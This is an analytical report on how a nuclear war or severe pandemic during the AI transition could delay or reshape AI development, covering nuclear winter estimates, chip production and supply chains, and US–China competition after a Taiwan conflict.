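# How a nuclear war or pandemic during the AI transition would change its outcome

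## What is being asked, and how severe a catastrophe must be to matter

Most lists of dangers to humanity as a whole include nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers usually study the three separately, but they can interact. Companies and governments are building AI systems that take on more and more intellectual work, and a nuclear war or severe pandemic during that effort would hit the people, factories, governments and alliances behind it. Humanity would very probably survive, but it might then manage AI better or worse than it otherwise would have.

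The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work, including AI research. It could end badly if humans permanently lost control to AI systems that do not pursue what their developers intend, or if a small group used AI to entrench a regime that nobody could remove. A non-AI catastrophe is a nuclear war or pandemic that kills on a mass scale and is not itself an AI system's action against human control. The question is whether such a catastrophe, if humanity survives it, makes a bad AI outcome more or less likely.

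The discussion goes back to a handful of essays. Brian Tomasik argued in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that disasters make war more likely and so encourage a race to build AI. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would leave more time for safety research, and in 2015 Nick Beckstead considered how a disaster short of extinction might affect the values of the civilisation that recovers. Nobody has observed a nuclear war or a mass-casualty pandemic in a world with advanced AI, so the evidence is indirect and comes from past wars, COVID-19, supply shocks and simple models.

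Most of the probability of a nuclear or pandemic catastrophe lies in events short of extinction. Tomasik's essay reprints the median estimates from a 2008 expert survey, which gave nuclear wars a 30 per cent chance of killing more than a million people, a 10 per cent chance of killing more than a billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The corresponding figures were 60, 5 and 0.05 per cent for natural pandemics, and 30, 10 and 2 per cent for the biggest engineered pandemic. These are old opinions, but by any of them the typical catastrophe would leave billions of survivors and an unfinished AI transition.

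### Four cases

"Catastrophe" covers too wide a range to reason about in one piece. Four cases of rising severity make the comparison manageable.

| Case | Deaths | Duration | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-like pandemic | Millions | Two to three years | A few per cent of world output in the worst year |
| Pandemic several times deadlier | Tens of millions or more | Probably several years | No modern precedent |
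| Regional nuclear war (India and Pakistan) | 27 to 164 million directly; from famine, anywhere from few to about 2.5 billion | From a few years of slight cooling to about a decade of severe cooling | Crop calories down 7 to 50 per cent in the pessimistic models |
| Large US–Russia or US–China exchange | About 360 million directly; over 5 billion from famine in the pessimistic models | More than ten years of cooling in the pessimistic models | Crop calories down about 90 per cent at the worst point |

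Only the COVID-like pandemic has happened to a modern economy. The nearest precedent for the deadlier one is the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions in a much smaller world population, but there were no semiconductor plants or data centres to keep staffed then. Losses would probably grow faster than deaths between the two pandemics. Most workers in power stations, ports and hospitals kept turning up during COVID-19, but more might have stayed at home if the disease had killed several times as many of them. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the effect.

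The nuclear figures all come from simulations. The last row is for a war in which bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies or neighbours. A war between the US and China alone would probably be smaller, since China had only about 500 warheads in 2024.

### Nuclear winter and the dispute over soot

Nuclear winter begins with burning cities. If the fires are intense enough, their heat lifts black soot roughly 12 kilometres up, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes it rise further, and it spreads around the globe. The surface becomes colder, darker and drier, and harvests fail even in countries that were not bombed.

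Models that combine climate, crops and fisheries estimate the size of the famine. In the smallest war they cover, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The blasts kill 27 million people, and the fires send 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. At the end of the second year, 255 million people have no food. With 500 weapons of 100 kilotons, the fires produce 47 million tonnes of soot, and 2.5 billion people have no food. The large exchange uses 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons and produces 150 million tonnes of soot. Temperatures over cropland fall by as much as 14.8°C, and 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people modelled (the 2010 population) have no food.

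These totals depend on assumptions about behaviour as much as on physics. The assumptions are that international trade in food stops, stocks run out in the first year, half the grain that now feeds livestock goes to people, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. If food is instead shared evenly across the world, all feed grain goes to people and households waste nothing, there is enough for everyone in the same models even after the 47-million-tonne war. The famine toll therefore depends partly on whether governments cooperate, which also matters a great deal for AI.

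The national results matter because the United States and China lead in AI. After the 5-million-tonne war, calories available in the United States fall by 11 per cent if farmers keep their livestock as before, and rise by 71 per cent if half the feed goes to people. After the 47-million-tonne war, even with that diversion, they fall by 79 per cent in the United States and 82 per cent in China. An India–Pakistan war could therefore leave every American AI laboratory intact but, depending on its size, leave the staff either well fed or starving. Ozone loss would add to the damage. Estimates collected in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) put the global loss after a 5-million-tonne war at 20 to 25 per cent in older simulations and about 40 per cent in newer ones.

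Researchers disagree about whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere. Two groups, one from universities and civilian research centres and the other from Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, modelled the same war of 100 small weapons and reached opposite conclusions. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the difference to the source of the soot and the kind of fire each group assumed. None of the runs in the Los Alamos paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, produced a nuclear winter, but the paper also shows how narrow the disagreement is. When the Los Alamos group placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, it got much the same climate effects as earlier researchers. When it simulated the fires first, they produced 3.7 million tonnes, nearly all of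 which stayed below 12 kilometres and soon left the atmosphere.

So the key issue is fire, and how much there is to burn in a modern city. Alan Robock, a leading nuclear-winter researcher, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had run the simulation too briefly, and had left out the heat that water vapour releases as clouds form, which drives a plume higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations over a range of fuel loads and defended their wind speeds, but agreed that the missing cloud heat would take more work to address. The objection about cloud heat looks serious, because in later plume simulations that include moisture, soot reaches the stratosphere when relative humidity is about 50 per cent or more, which is common in much of the world.

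Another set of simulations produced results between those of the two camps. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found no global cooling when fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. With 16 grams per square centimetre and 100 simultaneous fires resembling the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, but the effect on sunlight lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier models.

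The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, did not settle the matter. The committee ran no models of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest has fewer than half the weapons in the 4,400-warhead war behind the worst famine figure. The committee judged that a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. It found the greatest uncertainty in fires and their emissions, and in how people and institutions would respond.

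Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and at weapons laboratories have disagreed on this question since the 1980s, and he suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their results. He plainly sympathises with the university scientists, who often want disarmament, but neither side's motives can settle how much fuel there would be to burn. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

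The effects of a regional nuclear war depend on the unresolved soot question. The worst damage could stay in South Asia, or much of the northern hemisphere could go hungry for years. The answer matters less for a large exchange, because 360 million direct deaths, many of them in the countries that lead in AI, would transform AI development even without any soot. Extinction is unlikely in either a regional or a large war. One scientist on the pessimistic side of the soot debate put the chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

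### Catastrophe as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the usual vocabulary in his book *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin. An existential risk *factor* is something that raises the chance of such an outcome without being its direct cause, much as poor diet raises the chance of a heart attack. Its size is a difference between two conditional probabilities:

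contribution of F = P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F at its lowest achievable level)

Here X is the existential catastrophe and F the factor. For an event C that either happens or does not, such as a nuclear war during the AI transition, and whose chance could in principle fall to zero, this becomes:

contribution of C = P(C) × [P(X | C) − P(X | not C)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war humanity survives has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a bad AI outcome from 20 to 30 per cent. The possibility of war then adds one percentage point to the overall chance of a bad AI outcome. If the war would instead lower that chance from 20 to 15 per cent, the possibility of war would subtract half a point, and preventing the war would raise the risk from AI by that amount. Most of the disagreement about this subject is over whether such a war would raise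 or lower the chance of a bad AI outcome, and by how much.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Ord roughly estimates that great-power war effectively poses more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that he puts the chance of nuclear war itself ending humanity at 1 in 1,000. The gap suggests that, in his view, most of the danger from great-power war comes from its effect on other risks, including AI. But neither number rests on a model, and other people's guesses are wide enough to include both. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a range of 0.05 to 2 per cent for existential catastrophe *directly* due to war in the next century. Ord has since written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine moved the nuclear powers substantially closer to danger,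 which affects P(C) but not the bracketed term.

Every estimate of the bracket should include only what a war itself changes. Great powers that go to war probably distrusted each other beforehand, and that distrust would have harmed the AI transition even without a war. Simply comparing worlds with and without war would wrongly attribute that harm to the war.

### When AI helps to cause the catastrophe

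An AI race could also provoke the war. The argument starts from the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states go to war at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer. Fearon argued that rational states still fight when they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, when each hides what it knows about its own strength, or, more rarely, when the prize cannot be divided.

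A rapid AI takeoff, in which AI automates research and weapons improve far faster than before, would aggravate the problems of trust and secrecy. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks can expect retaliation. A state far enough ahead in AI might find a way to disarm or dominate its rivals without that fear. A rival that foresees this may conclude that its best chance is to strike while it still can. Because each government knows less about its opponent's laboratories than about its own, one might go to war over a lead that does not exist. Leaders would also have little time and no precedent, and could start a war by mistake, even if none of these calculations justified it.

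This reasoning is theoretical and could be wrong. Good AI tools might help governments understand each other and find bargains, although leaders would need time to trust the tools and the danger could arrive first. Even someone with no view on whether a takeoff would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war has cause for concern. If it were equally likely to multiply the yearly risk by ten or divide it by ten, the average would be about five times today's risk.

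AI could contribute more directly to a pandemic, by helping someone design or produce a pathogen. The working rule is to classify a catastrophe by who is acting. A war that governments start because they fear a rival's AI and an outbreak that a person causes with an AI system's help are both non-AI catastrophes. An attack that an AI system launches against human control is an AI catastrophe and falls outside the question.

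### How much severity each route needs

No single level of severity determines whether a catastrophe matters for AI, because catastrophes could affect the transition in several ways, some of which require far more destruction than others. Physical disruption requires the most destruction, or at least destruction in particular places. A war could destroy chips and data centres and kill the researchers who use them, while a pandemic could idle them. Uneven losses could then change which countries and companies lead. If the damage slowed everyone, alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) might have time to catch up with capabilities (what the systems can do). The delay would have to be long relative to the transition, so a two-year disruption would matter much more if the transition takes five years than if it takes forty.

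A much less severe catastrophe can still affect the AI transition through politics. Fear of losing a war may be enough to make a state start a crash programme, which puts speed ahead of caution in obtaining a technology. COVID-19 led to the emergency authorisation of vaccines and to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up their development. Some people regard both as models for faster oversight of AI. Governments also took emergency powers, which can outlast the emergency and change the survivors' values. A pandemic of that size can also change public trust in science and government, and how much attention voters and officials have left for AI.

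The death toll alone is a poor guide to how much a catastrophe would change the outcome of the AI transition. A COVID-like pandemic could change the outcome through its effect on politics while leaving AI hardware intact. A regional war could change it by causing hunger, or it could have almost no effect. After a large nuclear exchange, the transition would probably stop for years, and its outcome would depend on who restarted it and how much they feared one another.

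## What war or disease would do to chips, data centres and researchers

Companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips. These chips and the running time on them are called compute, the main physical input to AI. A catastrophe could destroy or switch off chips already in data centres (the stock) or stop factories from making new ones (the flow). Losing the flow alone would do a great deal of harm, because the stock grows so fast that most of the chips AI companies expect to use in two years have not been made yet.

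### Two years without new chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page found that the stock of computing power rose 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI puts the average since 2022 higher, at 3.3-fold a year, but that includes a surge in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT.

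Suppose, then, that the stock doubles every N = 9 months, and that a catastrophe stops all production for two years but leaves existing chips running. After t months:

stock without the halt = S × 2^(t/N)

stock with the halt = S × e^(−δt/12)

Here S is the stock at the start and δ is the yearly rate at which chips fail.

Estimates of δ vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* derives about 9 per cent a year from a training run at Meta, in which 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips had 220 chip and memory faults in 54 days. Some of those faults may have needed only a restart, so the loss could be lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 30 per cent a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average.

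| Scenario | Stock after 24 months (start = 100) | Share of the stock without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 635 | 100% |
| Halt, no failures | 100 | 16% |
| Halt, δ = 0.09 | 84 | 13% |
| Halt, δ = 0.3 | 55 | 9% |

Nearly all of the loss is missed growth, since broken chips account for only 45 of the 580 missing units even at the higher failure rate. If the factories then restarted at their old output and growth rate, they would replace the failed chips within about two to five months, and the industry would run roughly two years behind its old schedule. This assumption is optimistic, because anything that shut every factory would probably damage some of them. The result also depends on N. If growth had already slowed to a doubling every 18 months, the halt would leave between a fifth and a third of the expected stock.

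The higher failure rate looks too pessimistic for current chips. Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Google claims to run eight-year-old chips at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server built on the A100, a chip from 2020. These are the companies' claims about their own equipment, but Titan is a single machine from 2012.

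The often-quoted three-year lifetime of an AI chip is how long it stays profitable. According to figures reported by Fortune (2026), an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. During a halt in chip production there would be no newer chips, so owners would have a strong reason to keep the old ones running. The old chips could still do advanced work. The median gap between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

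Progress in AI capabilities would probably slow less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points to a large reserve of compute that the leading developers do not control. A developer with a tenth of the world's compute could keep growing during a halt by outbidding other users, or a government could seize compute on its behalf. Researchers would also keep finding ways to get more from each chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that efficiency is improving fast enough for smaller models to match today's best ones soon. But researchers test such improvements with experiments that also use compute, so this progress would probably slow too.

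### Where one loss stops the rest

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that AI chips are designed, fabricated and then packaged. Nvidia, Google and others design them. Fabrication plants, or fabs, then print the circuits on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, supply a special fast memory. TSMC packages this memory with the processor, and the finished chips go to data centres that need enormous amounts of electricity.

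Losing any one step would stop production, but some losses would take effect sooner than others. Without ASML's factory, existing fabs could keep working for a time, but nobody could equip new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the processor leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so if TSMC's fabs were lost, finished chips would run out about four months later. Packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment, so losing it would cut off supply in about 8 weeks. A power failure stops a data centre as soon as its backup runs out.

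The steps also differ in how much capacity AI companies could take from other industries. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12 per cent of its leading-edge processor output. Most of the remaining processor output went into phones, computers and network equipment, so if a war destroyed half of the leading-edge fabs, AI companies might keep their supply by outbidding phone makers. Losing half of the fast-memory plants would cut AI chip output by roughly half, because there are few other buyers to outbid. War damage to memory plants in South Korea could therefore matter as much as war damage in Taiwan.

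This spare capacity is shrinking and would not help if all of TSMC's Taiwanese plants were lost at once. The step that most limits AI chip production also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory since then, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. Processor output should become a tighter limit as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, so industry can expand one step quickly when money is plentiful and the other steps still work. After a large war, several steps might fail together.

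Data centres are harder to eliminate than fabs because there are more of them, but they are unevenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Its *AI data centers* page covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's total. A war confined to India and Pakistan would leave almost all of this hardware intact. A large nuclear exchange could disable much of it by destroying power stations and transmission lines, even if no data centre were hit. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above a country could also damage power grids over a wide area, though how badly is uncertain.

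### How long the world would take to replace Taiwan's fabs

A war over Taiwan is the most discussed way of losing most of the flow of chips at once. Such a war need not go nuclear, but a nuclear war between the United States and China would probably include one. Published estimates of the delay vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, cites a report estimating that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a forecast that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

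Much of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Catching up with TSMC means making equally advanced chips, which rival firms can work towards in their existing plants. To restore world output, companies would have to replace an enormous number of fabs, along with the Taiwanese suppliers whose materials fabs in other countries depend on. The 15-year forecast also assumes that much of the knowledge would be lost with the factories. TSMC's engineers get an unusually high share of working chips from each wafer, and a new plant without them might run for years at a fraction of its planned output.

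The estimates also don't account for who would get the chips that surviving plants could make. AI companies are rich and governments regard their chips as strategic, so the supply of AI chips would probably recover before the supply for cars or phones. Fifteen years therefore looks too long for AI alone. Twenty months looks short, because building a large fab takes years even in peacetime and investors would hesitate while the war might still spread.

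The forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a middle estimate, expecting the loss of TSMC to delay advanced AI by a few years. They reasoned that Nvidia would have to win capacity at Samsung from existing customers, adapt its designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils for the circuits) and solve early manufacturing faults. Someone would then have to build more fabs to reach the old volume. If Nvidia were already using most of Samsung's capacity when the war began, there would be little spare capacity for it to move to. A few years is the most plausible delay from a war that destroys Taiwan's plants and little else, but this is an untested judgement.

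Taiwan's plants could also stop without being bombed. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, considered whether Taiwan might wreck its own fabs to keep them from an invader. They thought an open threat to demolish the plants would lack credibility and that quiet sabotage of key machines was more believable. Evacuating the essential engineers would have a similar effect, but Yadav and Reason considered this unlikely because someone would have to identify the right people in time. Even undamaged fabs would need willing staff, foreign engineers and imported materials.

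Developers could partly make up for a loss of advanced chips by using older ones. Yadav and Reason suggest that training an advanced model on older types of chip might multiply the total cost by 10 to 20, or less. A government could choose to pay that, but it would need many more chips and much more power to get the same result. Which government could do this first is a separate question from how long the total delay would be.

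*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an early attempt to include such delays in a forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. One of the paper's conditions for AGI by 2043 was that no war, pandemic or depression derailed progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that a once-a-century event has about a 20 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, and that the chance of at least one of five such events is about 63 per cent. They expected AGI to arrive late in the period if it arrived at all, so a delay of a few years could easily push it past 2043.

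The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the deadline. Over a five-year AI transition, the same yearly rates give about a 5 per cent chance of a given event and a 22 per cent chance of at least one of five. Missing a date by three years is also weak evidence about whether the eventual outcome is better or worse.

### Two shocks that AI development absorbed

AI kept advancing through the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, when carmakers and electronics firms had to halt production for lack of parts. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Nvidia's total installed computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, a period that includes the whole shortage, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Long averages can hide a bad year, but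 Nvidia's shipments of H100-family chips rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 422,000 in the fourth, as the shortage was ending, according to Epoch AI's table of chip sales.

AI's survival of the chip shortage is good evidence that it can withstand a general shortage in which its suppliers keep working, but almost no evidence about what would happen if it lost them. The parts in shortest supply were mostly cheap, older types, such as the chips that control displays, while AI depends on the most advanced ones. The shortage also arose because world chip production failed to keep up with unusually high demand, not because production collapsed.

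In late February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, halting most tanker traffic out of the Persian Gulf. This cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by 20 per cent and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 per cent. Taiwan and South Korea, where the most important fabs are, get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, so the disruption could have threatened chip production.

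In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026), an economist who studies AI and disclaimed any expertise in war or energy judged the risk to Asian fabs to be low. TSMC used about 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but the bill was only $3 billion, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. Its operating profit was more than half of its revenue, so it would remain profitable even if the price of power rose tenfold. The Persian Gulf also supplies a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, but the economist expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers.

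It described a greater risk to data centres that were planned but not yet built. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000, so owners would keep existing machines running. But a rise of 10 to 20 per cent in total costs could lead companies to cancel some projects in Europe and Asia. Iranian strikes also hit ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon and Oracle in the Gulf. Gulf investors, who had been putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, might have had less to spend.

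Later figures fit this forecast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the argument holds only while fuel and materials go to whoever pays most. TSMC can pay almost any price for gas delivered by tanker. After a nuclear war, tankers might not sail, and a government facing famine might send electricity to water pumps and fertiliser plants first. Epoch AI excluded a dramatic escalation from its conclusion.

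### When the machines survive but the workers do not come in

A pandemic damages no equipment, but it could leave too few people at work to run it. The most critical jobs are those that nobody can do from home and few people can learn quickly. Power-station operators come first because everything else stops without them. Next are fab technicians and the engineers who service lithography machines. Yadav and Reason note that these machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them.

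Data centres need fewer people, but still some. Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A large run stops within hours unless software or staff isolate each fault and restart the work. Smaller jobs are less fragile. At the failure rates used earlier, the stock of chips would shrink by only about 1 to 3 per cent each month if nobody replaced broken ones.

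AI researchers can mostly work from home, as they did during COVID-19. Most research teams would still be able to function even if a pandemic killed a few per cent of working-age people, although a small group with rare knowledge could be hard to replace. Fear and caring for sick relatives would probably keep far more people away from work than death would. This makes chip production, which needs workers on site, more exposed than research. A deadly pandemic might slow the growth of compute for a year or more while researchers carried on with the chips they had.

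AI that does part of the research would further reduce dependence on people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Rising use shows that researchers find them worth running, but not how much would get done if half the researchers were ill, since people still choose the goals and check the results. Coding agents also cannot repair a lithography machine or a power line, so for now automation protects research, the part of AI development that a pandemic threatens least.

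A pandemic could also make employers want more automation. *Pandemics and Automation* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo, found that companies adopted industrial robots faster after earlier outbreaks, especially when the outbreak was severe and came with a deep recession. Machines cannot catch a disease, so they become more valuable to employers whose workers have fallen ill. The same should be true of AI that does office work, and the extra demand would bring AI developers more money.

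That last step is an inference. The outbreaks in the study were far smaller than COVID-19, and factory robots are an established product that companies can order. A pandemic severe enough to close fabs could raise demand for AI while cutting the supply of chips. In a mild pandemic, the extra demand might have the larger effect and even speed up AI development, but in a severe one, manufacturers would be unable to make the chips that buyers wanted.

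### The delay in each case

No published study estimates the delay for all the cases, so the figures below are rough judgements from the evidence above. Only the first row is based on direct observation. Regional nuclear war has two rows because the delay depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

| Case | Installed chips | New chips | Likely delay to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-like pandemic | Keep running | Supply keeps growing | Little or none |
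| Pandemic several times deadlier | Intact, but some idle for lack of staff or power | Output falls for months or longer | Months to about two years |
| Regional nuclear war, little soot | Intact outside South Asia | Some disruption to trade and investment | Probably less than a year |
| Regional nuclear war, heavy soot | Mostly intact, but short of power and staff | Production in East Asia may stop | Several years, perhaps a decade |
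| Large US–Russia or US–China exchange | Many destroyed or without power | Production stops almost everywhere | Probably more than a decade |

The heavy-soot row shows how a war could stop AI development in countries that were not bombed. Taiwan and South Korea import much of their food and fuel. If exporting countries kept their harvests, as the pessimistic famine models assume, fab workers would go hungry even though the fabs were undamaged. Continued trade in food could shorten the delay by years.

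After a large nuclear exchange, the surviving chips would not last through a slow recovery. At the failure rates in the worked example, 5 to 41 per cent of them would still work after ten years of continuous use. Chips switched off and stored in dry conditions might last longer. Restarting AI development would still require new fabs, and the 15-year estimate for replacing Taiwan's output assumes that most other countries can still help.

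## Which countries and companies would lead AI development afterwards

Wars and pandemics do uneven damage, so they could change which countries and companies lead AI development. Whoever leads when development resumes will have the most influence over how carefully it proceeds. The size of the lead also matters, because a developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months to test a system and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow.

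### Who leads today

The United States has 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, compared with China's 10 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

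Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are outside the United States, where host governments could seize them in an emergency.

The United States has a much smaller advantage in people than in compute. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) credits China with nearly half of the world's top AI researchers and says that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months. If compute doubles every nine months, a sevenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of roughly two years, much longer than the lead in what the models could do. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to use each one well. The number of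 chips each country has is therefore only a rough guide to who would lead after a catastrophe.

Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model themselves. People in countries with no frontier developer therefore already have AI that is only some months behind the best.

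The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in building frontier AI models. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's data, they account for nearly all the compute used to train recent frontier models. Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, is based in London, but Europe as a whole has little hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a figure of about 5 per cent for Europe's share of world AI compute in 2031.

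### Could China catch up after a war over Taiwan?

Taiwan makes nearly all the chips behind the American lead in AI. In January 2026 it supplied 94 per cent of US imports of graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip, according to the data company Chmura. A war that stopped this supply would hurt both countries, but people disagree about which it would hurt more.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* very tentatively suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage because China also relies on Taiwan. During a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and pursue smugglers harder. It would still have TSMC's Arizona plants and whatever Intel could make. Capturing Taiwan might not help China much even if the fabs survived, since much of TSMC's expertise lies with engineers who might refuse to work for an occupier.

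Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see more opportunity for China. American export controls already stop China from buying the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose from a cut in supply, which could let it catch up or pull ahead. A close race would also be worse for safety than a clear lead by either country, because neither side could pause without risking falling behind.

The United States leads in AI chip production, at least for now. Epoch AI's report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, estimates that the company will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Even that small output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and fast memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei might make just under 1 million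 H100-equivalents a year by 2028. China has also relied on smuggled chips, which made up about a third of all its AI compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

A simple calculation shows how long China would need to catch up on hardware. Suppose the United States receives no new chips at all, China makes p a year, and chips in both countries fail at a yearly rate δ. If the American stock starts out larger by G, China draws level after t years:

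t = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/p)

G is about 10.6 million H100-equivalents, based on the Stanford total and the national shares. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, as it recently did, and the shares stay the same, G rises to about 27.6 million. The table uses a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, the lower rate from the earlier calculation of chip losses.

| American advantage at the start | Chinese output per year | Time for China to draw level |
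|---|---|---|
| 10.6 million | 1 million | About 7 years |
| 27.6 million | 1 million | About 14 years |
| 27.6 million | 12 million | About 2 years |

An output of 12 million is the low end of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in 2030 if Chinese memory production grew very fast. China would need several years to reach that output, during or just after a war. At the output Epoch AI considers likely for 2028, the United States would keep the larger stock for so long that the AI transition might end before China caught up.

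The United States would also make some chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that TSMC was raising output at its first Arizona fab and planned to install equipment in the second in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and they doubted that the United States could be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. In a war in 2027, Arizona might produce chips faster than anyone outside Taiwan could package them.

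China would also find it harder to use the chips it had. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, but adds that developers could train on them at extra cost if they had to. A war would force them to, though the handicap may shrink, since Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some training runs had already begun to use Chinese chips.

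### How the United States could still lose its lead

Chip sales before a war could change how much computing power China has when it begins. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the sale would nearly triple a Chinese stock of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

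China could also gain access to Taiwan's fabs without destroying them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a blockade, or a settlement after some fighting, in which Washington agrees to loosen export controls or to share technology from TSMC or ASML. American leaders who did not expect AI to become very powerful might think this a minor concession. The calculation above would not apply then, because China would get new advanced chips while the United States might get fewer.

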